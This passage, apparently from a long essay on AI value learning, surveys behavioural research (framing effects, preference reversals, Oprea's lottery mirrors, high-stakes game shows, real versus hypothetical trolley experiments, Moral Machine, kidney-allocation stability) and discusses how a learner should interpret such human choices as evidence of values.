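The unpopular pair is $10 better in both outcomes. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined options to 86 other people, all of them chose the better pair. The people in the original group presumably wanted more money too, but hadn't added up the options. A different group showed a similar pattern when they played a modified version for real payoffs.

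Another set of problems involved small sums, with one participant in ten playing for real money. Given a choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% took the $30. When both chances were cut to a quarter, to a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. Economists call this shift the common ratio effect. A separate group played a two-stage game with a 75% chance of elimination in the first stage. Those who survived got either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, whichever they had picked beforehand. The overall odds were again 25% and 20%, but 74% picked the $30. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as certain, although they had only a 25% chance of reaching the second stage.

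Both wordings of the disease problem, by contrast, lead to choices that a sensible person could defend. Some people would rather be certain of saving 200, and others can't accept 400 certain deaths when there is a chance of preventing them all. Even someone who is sure that one of the answers is a mistake may not be able to say which. In an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, people were less attracted to a vaccine that worked in half of all cases than to one that gave full protection against one of two equally common strains, although both cut the risk of disease from 20% to 10%. Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is hard to tell whether people overvalue eliminating a risk or undervalue reducing it.

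Although they regard the extra sense of security as an illusion created by the wording, they also suggest that people buy insurance partly as protection against worry. If people do worry less after the second vaccine, its description has given them something they care about, and a learner that ignored this would leave out a benefit.

If a framing effect is a mistake, the learner should model the distortion and subtract it. In the disease problem, the difference between people's answers under the two wordings is equivalent to about 2.2 units of reward at β = 1. The answers don't show how much of that difference each wording caused, so any statistical correction has to assume how much to attribute to each.

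### What the wording tells people

The argument that framing effects are mistakes depends on the two descriptions being equivalent, and people may have good reason to treat them as different. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie pointed out that speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more inclined to call a glass half empty if it was full a moment ago, so a listener who hears "half empty" learns something about the glass's past. Sher and McKenzie called this information leakage.

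Mince labelled "80% lean" is the same as mince labelled "20% fat", but a shopper might reasonably wonder why a label mentions the fat. Kühberger cites research in which this kind of framing effect shrank or disappeared once people could also consume the product. We would expect this if people had been using the label as a clue to the product's quality and then had better evidence.

The disease problem describes only part of the sure programme's outcome. For example, "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel proposed that many people read this as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". Suppose someone wants to save as many lives as possible and takes "at least" to mean about 50 more. Under the lives-saved wording, they expect the sure programme to save 250 people and the gamble to save 200. Under the deaths wording,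 they expect 450 deaths with the sure programme and 400 with the gamble. So they choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second, without making a mistake or changing their values.

If this is right, completing the descriptions should remove the effect, and several small studies found that it did. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* (DeKay and Dou, 2024) tested many more combinations of complete and incomplete descriptions and found that they could amplify, eliminate or reverse the effect. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) then repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. The table shows the share who chose the sure option, where "saved" and "die" stand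 for the corresponding words in each scenario.

| What the descriptions mention | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual version, with half the sure option missing | 76.2% | 52.5% | 23.7 |
| Both sides of both options | 75.0% | 65.1% | 9.9 |
| Only the sure option's good side and the gamble's bad side | 88.7% | 79.3% | 9.4 |
| Only the sure option's bad side and the gamble's good side | 38.0% | 17.7% | 20.3 |

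Completing the descriptions removed more than half of the usual gap and left a clear majority for the sure option under both wordings. In the last two rows, changing which facts people read moved their choices by 51 points under the "saved" wording and 62 under the "die" wording. The wording itself had a much smaller effect. Someone can get most people to gamble without using the word "die" by saying that 400 people will not be saved and mentioning only the gamble's good side.

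These figures show that missing facts matter, but not that people fill them in with "at least". People may instead respond to whether the stated facts sound good or bad. DeKay found that the simplest versions of the two theories make identical predictions for every wording in the experiment. The "at least" theory also fits poorly with the finding that the gamble's description influenced people nearly twice as much as the sure option's, since Mandel had found that people were less likely to read "at least" into an incomplete gamble. And it can't explain the 9.9 points that remained when nothing was missing. The model that accounted for those points assumed that "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", so the "saved" wording makes the sure option's bad side easier to accept.

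How a value learner should treat a choice depends heavily on whether the person drew inferences from the missing facts or overlooked them. Someone who infers that extra people will survive has made a sound choice on the information they thought they had. The learner should keep that choice at full weight and correct its own record of the options from "200 saved" to "at least 200 saved". If it instead treated the wording's effect as a distortion and removed it, it would miss clear evidence that this person wants to save as many lives as possible. Someone who overlooked the other 400 people chose on an incomplete view of the facts, so the learner should correct for the wording's effect.

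### When there is no settled preference

Both explanations so far assume that people have a view about the options before anyone asks. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published evidence against this assumption. They kept the options the same and changed only the kind of answer people had to give.

Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90. Both pay $9 on average. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose the safer bet from a pair like this but put a higher price on the long shot, a pattern called preference reversal. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars makes people think mainly about the size of the prize, while choosing makes them think more about their chance of winning.

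Reversals can cost people money. Suppose Omar prices the safer bet at $8 and the long shot at $12, but would choose the safer bet over the long shot. A trader could sell him the long shot for $12, exchange it for the safer bet, and then buy the safer bet back for $8. Omar would be $4 poorer and own neither bet. He has clearly made a mistake somewhere, but a learner can't determine whether to rely on his prices or his choice.

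Slovic argued in 1995 that there may be no fact about which option a person really prefers. On this view, Omar constructs his preferences as he prices and chooses, so neither his prices nor his choice shows what he really prefers. The economist Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, finds this more convincing than the idea that people consult true preferences stored in their heads. A person may be worried about money, pleased with a glass of wine and annoyed by a mosquito bite without having an overall sense of how well life is going. They work that out only if somebody asks, and the weight they give the mosquito bite may depend on how the question came up.

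Bernheim adds that consistent answers don't prove a settled preference, because a person who combines the same considerations in the same way will reach similar conclusions each time. If 72% of people choose the sure programme on Monday and again on Friday, a learner could still have measured only the considerations that the lives-saved wording brings to mind.

Much of what researchers call framing fits this account well. Kühberger separates equivalent descriptions, as in the disease problem, from emphasis framing, where the descriptions highlight different considerations. For example, government aid to the poor is both a humanitarian act and an expense. Someone who supports it when it is described one way and opposes it when it is described the other way may care about both things without having decided how to balance them. Of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, about 60%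 dealt with emphasis and about 20% with equivalent descriptions.

If a preference is constructed, r(A) − r(B) has no hidden value, so the learner cannot recover one by subtracting a distortion from the answer. The learner can still use the answer as partial evidence, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, by recording that Omar cares about large prizes and about his chances of winning while leaving open how much of one he would trade for the other.

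### Oprea's lotteries without risk

The curve that explains the disease problem came from experiments with lotteries. If it reflects how people feel about gains, losses and risk, a value learner should respect it. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argued that it mostly reflects mistakes people make when something is hard to value.

Oprea's participants put prices on sets of 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which he called a deterministic mirror, they would receive the average of all 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contained $25 and the other 10 were empty, the lottery gave a 90% chance of $25 and the mirror paid exactly $22.50. The mirror is worth $22.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk, so anyone who gives it another price is making a mistake.

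With the lotteries, people behaved as prospect theory predicts. They reacted too strongly to unlikely gains and losses and too weakly to likely ones, and they gave losses 1.5 to 2 times as much weight as gains. But they did much the same with the mirrors, where the pattern for likely and unlikely outcomes was 97% as strong and apparent loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with the mirrors also tended to value the lotteries further from their average payouts, with a correlation of 0.68.

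Oprea concluded that we can learn little about people's tastes from these patterns and should not use them to judge what is good for people. He claimed that lottery prices are an unreliable guide to people's attitudes to risk, not that people have no such attitudes. In another group of students, who had five times the usual incentives, the mirrors resembled the lotteries less closely, at 82% for the main pattern and 54% for loss aversion.

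Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) suspected that many participants had misunderstood the mirrors. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, they found that 75% of participants had got at least one comprehension question wrong. Most of the other 25% valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent prices, such as paying more for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

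Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, responded that the questions were meant to train people, and that their error rate fell sharply as they worked through them. He also showed that the critics' result depended on using the median. Among people who made no errors in the questions, the mean price of every mirror still departed from its true value in the direction prospect theory predicts. Simonsohn defended the median in a follow-up post, *“Complexity” 2* (2025).

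These results are compatible. A typical careful participant priced the mirrors correctly, and a minority made large errors, mostly in one direction. Oprea takes the direction as a sign of a common mental shortcut, but careless answers could produce it too. Suppose a list offers prices from $0 to $25 for a 10% chance of $25, which is worth $2.50 on average. Nine-tenths of the list lies above $2.50, so someone who ticks a price at random will nearly always pay too much. For a 90% chance of $25, the same person will nearly always pay too little. Simonsohn suggests that carelessness also explains the correlation between lotteries and mirrors, since a person who answers carelessly in one task is likely to do so in the other.

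Experiments with simpler choices have given conflicting results. Ferdinand Vieider found that people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically when they only had to pick one of two options. George Wu, another critic, also tested choices between two options but found large differences in how people treated the two.

The largest test so far supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people and either emphasised that the mirror-like tasks involved no risk or checked whether each person had understood this. They studied the common ratio effect and people's reluctance to take small gambles, which differ slightly from the patterns Oprea studied. Both effects remained strong when there was risk but became much weaker without it among people who weren't confused. Further analysis of the remaining effects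 gave no reason to think that the risky choices were mistakes.

That makes Oprea's mirrors weak evidence that prospect theory's patterns come from difficulty alone, but it doesn't make the patterns reasonable. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, points out that Kahneman and Tversky called some consequences of their theory "normatively unacceptable" in 1979. They also derived the theory from general features of perception, such as how people judge brightness and temperature, so finding its patterns in tasks without risk would not have surprised them. In Wakker's view, complexity helps explain prospect theory and is not a reason to replace it. Oprea stresses in his reply to Data Colada that prospect theory has always been a description of behaviour, and that researchers have long been unsure exactly what it describes.

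The dispute matters less for the disease problem than for prices and ratings. Simonsohn notes that people who answer a two-option question at random will split evenly. This would pull the answers under both wordings towards 50% and make the framing effect look smaller, so carelessness can't have created it. The standard choice model also handles this error reasonably well, by lowering β. But when people give prices or ratings, careless answers drift towards the middle of the scale, and a learner that assumes errors cancel out will treat the drift as a preference.

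### Telling the explanations apart

An experimenter could test for information leakage by telling people that a coin toss decided the wording. They would then have no reason to treat the wording as a hint, so any part of the framing effect that came from doing so should disappear. If people instead process the wording incorrectly, or construct a preference from whatever it brings to mind, knowing about the coin toss should make little difference.

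Mistakes that come from haste should become rarer when people take more care. Kühberger reports that framing effects shrink when experimenters make people deliberate, and Oprea's lottery patterns weakened among students with higher incentives. But people's thinking styles and skill with numbers hardly predict how susceptible they are to framing. A learner therefore can't solve the problem by learning only from clever or careful people.

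To distinguish a distorted preference from a constructed one, a researcher needs to ask the same question in several ways. If people have a settled preference, an estimate of how far the word "die" shifts their answers in one set of problems should also correct their answers in others, and the corrected answers should agree. If they construct their preferences, each new way of asking may give a new result. In Oprea's data, changing how people stated their prices moved those prices about four times as much as removing the risk did. A settled value would be hard to find in answers like that, although noise could account for some of the movement. Another useful test is to show people their inconsistency and see whether they change their answers, since people who recognise a mistake usually want to correct it.

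On present evidence, the case for calling a framing effect a mistake is strongest when people agree on what they want and a plainer presentation leads nearly everyone to the same answer. The pair of bets that cost people $10 meets both conditions. The two-stage game comes close, because the odds were fully stated and people were playing for real money. However, a player might reply that losing would hurt more after surviving the first stage. A learner can correct such choices with some confidence.

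Information better explains a framing effect when someone with relevant knowledge chose the words, or when the description leaves out something people have to guess. Food labels are one example. Another is a doctor who says "90% survive" rather than "10% die", which the patient may reasonably take as encouragement. The learner's account of the options should then include what the patient inferred.

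Constructed preferences are most plausible when people must trade off things they have never compared, and when their answers change with how they are asked. Omar's two bets fit this description, as does the choice between eliminating one risk and reducing another.

The disease problem seems to involve more than one of these. When DeKay used the standard descriptions, a learner with β = 1 would have estimated the sure option to be better by 1.16 under the "saved" wording and by 0.10 under the "die" wording. With complete descriptions, the estimates were 1.10 and 0.62, so both clearly favoured the sure option without the learner discounting any answers. Nobody has shown whether the remaining difference is a mistake or a sign that people had no settled view.

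## Do choices with extreme stakes reveal what people really value?

People have more reason to think carefully about whether a parent should have a dangerous operation than about which sandwich to choose, so the decision about the operation might seem a better guide to what they care about. Economists have often used a version of this argument to dismiss psychologists' experiments. Richard Thaler summed it up in 1986 as "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right", and pointed out that experimenters could test this claim.

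The opposite view is that people choose worse when the stakes are high, because they are under pressure and in an unfamiliar situation. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* gives two reasons to distrust answers about unusual life-and-death cases. Habits of thought that suit everyday life may work badly outside it, or the strange case may not trigger those habits. The philosopher Edouard Machery makes a related argument about the odd cases philosophers invent, and Armstrong's proposal to give less weight to choices in extreme situations relies on a similar worry.

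Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "extreme stakes", which combines three separate features of a choice: how large the stakes are, whether they are real, and whether the chooser faces a forced menu, a list of options that leaves out what they would have preferred to do. A family deciding on a parent's operation faces large, real stakes, but can usually ask for a second opinion or wait a week. In the 1981 disease problem, the 600 lives at stake were hypothetical, and the students had to pick one of two programmes. If people answer such a problem strangely, the number of lives may have nothing to do with it.

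### The price of refusing an insult

Experimenters can vary stakes most easily with money. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people reject low offers.

Earlier experiments with ultimatum games had found that larger sums made little difference. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested much larger sums in Indian villages. They expected that few proposers would risk a low offer with so much money at stake, so they designed the game to encourage low offers. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary, reports that the largest sum was 1,000 times the smallest and came to about a year's income.

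As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share of it, and responders became less likely to reject any given share. Responders turned down more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, but only one of 24 offers when a year's income was at stake. With so few games, the true rejection rate at the higher stake could plausibly have been as high as 20%, but rejections clearly fell as the stakes rose.

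The same values can lead villagers to reject unfair splits of small sums and accept unfair splits of large ones, so the large-sum results don't show that they never cared much about fairness. Suppose Meera would give up as much as 500 rupees to avoid accepting an insulting split. She would reject 20 rupees out of 200 and accept 2,000 out of 20,000. A learner that observes both choices can infer that refusing the insult is worth more than 20 rupees to her and less than 2,000. If it discarded the small choice as trivial or the large one as extreme, it would lose one of those bounds.

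Both of Meera's offers were 10%, so a learner that recorded only percentages would treat her choices as inconsistent and wrongly attribute this to error. The insult may also grow with the sum, since it is presumably more galling to watch somebody pocket 18,000 rupees than 180. The results for a month's income suggest that the price people put on the insult can be high, since a tenth of that sum is about three days' pay.

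Meera may take the 2,000 rupees and be ashamed of it the next morning, as people sometimes are after accepting a bribe. In that case the large sum tempted her away from something she values, much as the doughnut shop tempted Alice on her way to the vegetarian café. The learner can't tell from the amounts whether Meera valued the money more or gave in to temptation. Her view of the choice a week later would be some evidence, provided the learner assumes that her later view counts for more.

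### Half a million euros in a briefcase

Television producers can afford larger stakes than researchers. In the Dutch version of the game show *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant picks one of 26 sealed briefcases, each containing a prize between €0.01 and €5 million. She then opens the others a few at a time, which reveals prizes that hers doesn't contain. After every round a banker offers to buy her briefcase, and she either sells it or plays on. The game takes almost no skill and a scoreboard shows the remaining prizes, so her choices are mostly about risk.

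In *Deal or No Deal?* (2008), Post, van den Assem and colleagues studied 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. They classed contestants as unlucky if their prospects would be among the worst third at that stage of the game even after a good result with the next briefcase, and as lucky if their prospects would be among the best third even after a bad result. They also had students at Erasmus University play for real money in front of a host and a noisy audience, with the Dutch show's prizes divided by 10,000. The table shows how often players accepted the banker's offer.

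| Luck so far | Dutch television, average prize about €400,000 | Classroom, average prize about €40 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither good nor bad | 31% | 21% |
| Unlucky | 14% | 3% |
| Lucky | 25% | 19% |

Unlucky players were much more willing to gamble, even though the banker made them relatively generous offers, and the pattern was similar on television and in a classroom game with much smaller prizes. Television contestants accepted more offers overall than the students, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so Post and colleagues ran the classroom game again with prizes ten times as large. The new students stopped in the same round on average as the first group, and the highest offers they refused were 82.5% of the average remaining prize, compared with 82.4% in the game with smaller prizes.

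When one Dutch contestant, Frank, opened the briefcase that held his last large prize, €500,000, the average value of the remaining prizes fell from about €102,000 to about €2,500. Two rounds later he had an even chance of €10 or €10,000, worth €5,005 on average, and the banker offered him €6,000. He refused the offer and went home with €10.

Post and colleagues explain such choices with a version of prospect theory in which the reference point adjusts slowly. Suppose a contestant has an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figures, someone who has come to expect the average of €50,000 would sell that chance for €44,169. Someone who has just lost a much larger prize may still measure everything against €75,000. To that contestant, €25,000 looks like a loss and €75,000 like breaking even, so they would turn down any offer below €52,255. A model of this kind correctly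 predicted 85% of the Dutch contestants' decisions, compared with 76% for a standard model in which people care only about their final wealth.

A learner that discounted choices more heavily when more money was at stake would misinterpret Frank's choices. By the time he refused the €6,000, only €10,000 was at stake, a small sum by the standards of the show, so the learner would give this choice more weight than his earlier ones. But the situation was unusual because he had just lost the half million. To correct for that, the learner needs information about what happened before the choice as well as what was on offer.

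Whether a value learner should correct for Frank's disappointment depends on how long it would have lasted. If he would have felt cheated for years by a cheque for €6,000, then the cheque was worth less to him than the same amount would be to someone who found it in the street. If the feeling would have worn off by the weekend, he refused money he would soon have been glad to have. The programme recorded only his refusal, so the footage can't show which is true.

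The setting also raises doubts because contestants have only a few minutes to decide, in front of millions of viewers, unlike most people choosing a mortgage. Post and colleagues reply that contestants have had plenty of time beforehand to think about what they would do, and that they can consult a friend or relative during the game. Contestants are also not typical people. Dutch finalists had already passed up a guaranteed prize worth at least €20,000, so the most cautious may have dropped out before the final. That could explain why contestants are fairly bold in general, but not why the unlucky ones are bolder than the rest, because chance decides who is unlucky.

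### A month's income for the right answer

Nobody can prove that Frank's last choice was wrong, so researchers need questions with correct answers to find out whether high stakes prevent mistakes. For *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues asked 1,236 students in Nairobi several such questions. They offered some students a bonus of $1.30 and others $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

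People tend to give quick, wrong answers to one set of questions. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10, but it costs 5. Another question concerns a woman with a positive mammogram. Only 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Her chance of having cancer is about 7.8%, but people usually guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is. In a third task, students had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The table shows how many answers were correct.

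| Task | Bonus of $1.30 | Bonus of $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Rare diseases and similar problems, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same problems, in numbers of people | 25% | about 33% |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about drinking age | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement in the first row was statistically significant. The larger bonus also didn't protect students from anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. Yet the students were clearly trying, since they spent 39% longer on each question when $130 was at stake. The extra time apparently helped when they only had to distrust their first thought, but it did little for students who didn't know how to approach the problem. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results, and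 on average these forecasters expected the larger bonus to improve performance by about 25%.

These results count against both Thaler's slogan and the standard choice model, in which mistakes disappear as the difference in reward grows. Suppose a person picks the better of two options 60% of the time when it pays $1.30 more. If $130 is worth even ten times as much to them as $1.30, the model predicts that they will pick the better option 98% of the time when it pays $130 more. A learner that relied on this model would assign a low probability to a student getting the mammogram question wrong for $130. It might infer that the student didn't want the money, when the student wanted it very much but believed the wrong answer.

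Post and colleagues met a similar problem with the game show. Their model fitted the choices less well when it assumed errors of the same size at all stakes, and it made the Dutch contestants, who played for the largest prizes, appear much more erratic than the others. The model worked better when errors grew in proportion to the spread of the prizes. A designer can therefore lower β for large sums to stop the learner from treating people as almost infallible, without assuming that they choose worse when a lot is at stake.

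In the Nairobi experiment, Enke and colleagues deliberately tested only errors of reasoning and left out tasks that depend on taste. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a large bonus would change how people respond to the word "surcharge". Enke and colleagues note that high stakes often do change behaviour in tasks involving preferences.

### Real shocks and imaginary ones

Researchers can make life-and-death stakes as large as they like by making them imaginary. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one. Hardly anyone has been in such a position. Natalie Gold and colleagues found the usual pattern of judgements when they replaced the deaths with economic harms such as losing a job, so the deaths may affect people's answers less than one might expect. What people say in these studies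 also may not match what they would do.

Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this with mice. Students at Ghent University entered a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other just one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the situation and said what they would do.

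Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Among those who only imagined the cages, 34% said they would not press it. A learner with β = 1 would estimate that pressing is better by 0.66 based on the imagined choices and by 1.66 based on the real ones. The hypothetical answers therefore got the direction of the preference right but understated how strongly people favoured protecting the five.

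The presence of real mice may not explain all of that gap. The students in the laboratory had an experimenter behind them and a clock running. Those who imagined the cages had just finished ten other dilemmas, most of them more personal than pressing a button, and may still have had those in mind. The laboratory students also said afterwards that they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come, although most had felt very uncomfortable. This doubt reduces the expected harm but gives nobody a reason to prefer shocking five mice to shocking one.

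Bostyn et al. suggest two explanations for the gap. People with no experience of such situations may misjudge what they would do, or they may give hypothetical answers that make them look good. Refusing to hurt an innocent mouse sounds decent when five others won't actually suffer as a result. But people sometimes behave worse when the stakes are real than they say they would. In an earlier experiment by Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to harm others for money when the money and the harm were real.

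For a value learner, it also matters whether hypothetical answers predict the same person's behaviour. Bostyn et al. measured how strongly each student approved of sacrificing a few to save more in the ten dilemmas. Approval predicted the students' answers about imaginary mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no relationship). For the real cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, too small to distinguish from chance. Students who approved more strongly did press the button sooner, with less doubt and discomfort.

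Colman, Gold and Pulford criticised this finding in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, citing their own earlier comparisons to argue that hypothetical judgements probably do have some predictive power. Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group. The published figures look less decisive, because they imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real cages, which includes the hypothetical group's 2.14.

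A larger experiment has since supported the critics. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* describes two studies in which 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive real, painful electric shocks or to shock a third person instead. The people at risk were working with the experimenters. This time, answers to the traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. The evidence now favours keeping hypothetical answers but giving them less weight than real choices. A learner that has some real choices can estimate how much less by comparing the hypothetical answers with them.

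### When the menu leaves something out

Participants in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* made their choice twice, and about a third of them switched the second time. A learner built on the assumption that people repeat their choices would treat this as error and lower β. But participants switched mainly to spread the harm equally. Someone who shocked the single person in the first round and then let the other two be shocked in the second was applying one principle consistently. A single round offered no way to share the harm, so this principle became visible only when there was a second.

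Even in one round, people can choose the same option for many reasons. Researchers habitually label pressing the button "utilitarian" (aiming at the least total harm) and doing nothing "deontological" (following a rule against causing harm). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises this habit for building a disputed theory of moral judgement into the data. The participants who faced real shocks also mentioned fairness, a wish to avoid responsibility, and the belief that suffering is easier to bear in company. With two options and at least five motives, a choice gives only a rough idea of why someone made it.

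The largest survey of life-and-death choices made people pick from fixed options every time. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reported nearly 40 million decisions from visitors to a website about driverless cars. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness and social status. People tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

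In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the website's data to build a decision procedure for cars. They had about 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million people, or about 14 each. For each person, they fitted a model closely related to the standard choice model, in which an outcome's value is a weighted sum of features such as the number of pedestrians and their ages. They then averaged the weights across people. When the car meets a new dilemma, the system computes which outcome the whole population would elect. The researchers offered the system as a proof of concept. It treats the answers as people's real values, so the car's values leave out anything missing from the options the website offered.

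In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked people similar questions but let them choose to treat both kinds of person equally, an option the earlier menus had left out. Most people chose equal treatment for personal characteristics such as sex and social status. The forced choices alone would have suggested that the public wanted cars to discriminate.

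The two sets of answers are consistent, because the same reward function can produce both. Suppose people value equal treatment at 3, saving a doctor at 0.2 and saving a homeless person at 0. With β = 1 and only the last two options, the standard model predicts that 55% will choose the doctor. When equal treatment is added as a third option, the model predicts that 90% will choose it, about 5% the doctor and about 5% the homeless person. The 55% accurately reflects a small difference in value between two options that most people would rather not choose between.

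Discounting the forced choices would therefore not solve the problem. If the learner lowered β or dropped half the answers, it would have less information about how people choose between doctors and homeless people, and still none about whether they prefer equal treatment. It needs answers to questions that offer equal treatment as an option. Until then, it can use the forced choices to predict what people will do when they face the same two options, but not to set a policy for cars, because policymakers can ignore social status altogether.

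A defender of the original survey might reply that equal treatment is easy to ask for in a questionnaire, where it sounds fair, has no consequences, and spares people a painful decision. When a real car must hit somebody, treating people equally requires a specific rule, such as staying in its lane whoever is in the road, and people may like that rule less than the word "equally". This is a reasonable worry about any option that lets people avoid a hard question. But in the experiment with real shocks, people acted on a concern for equality when somebody would be hurt either way, which gives some reason to think the concern goes beyond talk. They were dividing harm between strangers, though, which is not quite the same as ignoring a stranger's age.

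Forced choices also sometimes reflect the only options available. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, no third option will save them both.

### Ten sessions about one kidney

Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people make this kind of choice consistently. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), they described pairs of patients and asked participants which patient should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, with only the order changing. For controversial pairs, participants changed their answers between about 10% and 18% of the time on average, and some people changed far more often than others.

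Asking people the same question more than once lets a learner measure the random part of their error instead of assuming it. If a person's two answers differ 18% of the time, and each is an independent draw from the standard model, the person picks their favoured patient 90% of the time. A single answer is therefore good but not conclusive evidence of which patient they favour. People also changed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it, as the model would predict for patients who seem almost equally deserving.

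The experiment doesn't show that high stakes made people inconsistent. The answers didn't affect who received a kidney, and Boerstler and colleagues didn't ask the same people to make a low-stakes choice ten times for comparison. Perfect consistency wouldn't have proved the answers right either, since Enke and colleagues' students were confident even when their answers were wrong.

In a follow-up on what these changes mean, *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Vijay Keswani and colleagues put kidney questions to more than 400 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed between about 6% and 20% of their answers. The researchers also fitted a decision rule to each person's answers in each session. For several people the rule itself shifted, as it would if someone gradually came to care more about a patient's age and less about time on the waiting list. Simple models trained on earlier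 answers became worse at predicting later ones.

A learner should treat wavering differently from a lasting change of mind. If someone wavers between two patients from one session to the next, the average of their answers is the best estimate of what they think. If they favour one patient for five sessions and the other for the next five, they may have changed their mind once and meant it, but the average makes them look undecided. The learner can tell these cases apart only if it keeps the order of the answers, which a dataset of unordered comparisons discards.

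## Are choices in unfamiliar environments evidence about values?

Hardly any participants in kidney-allocation studies have allocated an organ, but they all know what an illness and a waiting list are. In a stranger environment, people may not understand what they are choosing between. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, imagines someone playing a game on a very powerful computer who discovers that an apparently sentient species has evolved inside the game. Dai asks whether the player may shut the game down, whether it would help to save it first even if the player never meant to resume it, and whether it matters if copies of the same creatures are running elsewhere in the galaxy.

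A player would probably have a gut reaction to each question, which a value learner could record, but Dai doubts that the learner should trust it. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and people's gut instincts also come from a narrow range of situations. Dai used to think of human misjudgements as something like software bugs, which cause trouble only in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning suggested instead that people's value judgements make sense only in a small range of possible situations and are close to random everywhere else.

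Random judgements do more damage when a powerful system acts on them. Suppose a learner considers 1,000 strange futures, none better than today's world, and people's ratings of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-rated future will typically look about 32 points better than today's world. A system that searches for the highest-rated future therefore tends to choose one that people have greatly overrated.

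One critic asked Dai how a person's ranking of alien situations could be wrong, since the only standard for judging it seems to be that person's own values. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned in childhood or can defend with a good argument should count for more than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and a random extrapolation is more like the cosmic ray. The critic also expected to be indifferent between two alien situations rather than rank them at random. Dai partly agreed, suggesting that people judge their mental picture of a situation, so they can't judge one they can't picture. A learner that forced people to choose couldn't distinguish the choices they made without such a picture from their real preferences.

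### Conscious plants and natural products

Stuart Armstrong drew a practical rule from similar worries. His 2019 research agenda describes how to build a reward function, which he calls a utility function, from what a person wants at a particular time. The method starts with what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons in someone's mind that change one thing and hold the rest constant, such as wishing to be rich rather than poor.

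Nobody has all their partial preferences in mind at once, so the learner has to ask about them. But questions can create preferences, and a long conversation can create extreme ones. Armstrong therefore proposes one-step hypotheticals, short questions that leave people in their normal state of mind and don't lead them through a chain of reasoning.

A one-step hypothetical can still be about something bizarre, such as heaven or hell, or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong says answers to such questions should generally get less weight. People understand a concept through its usual links to other concepts, and extreme situations break those links. Someone who says it is fine to mow a lawn is thinking of grass that feels nothing. If grass were conscious, it's not clear that it would still be a plant in the sense that person had in mind.

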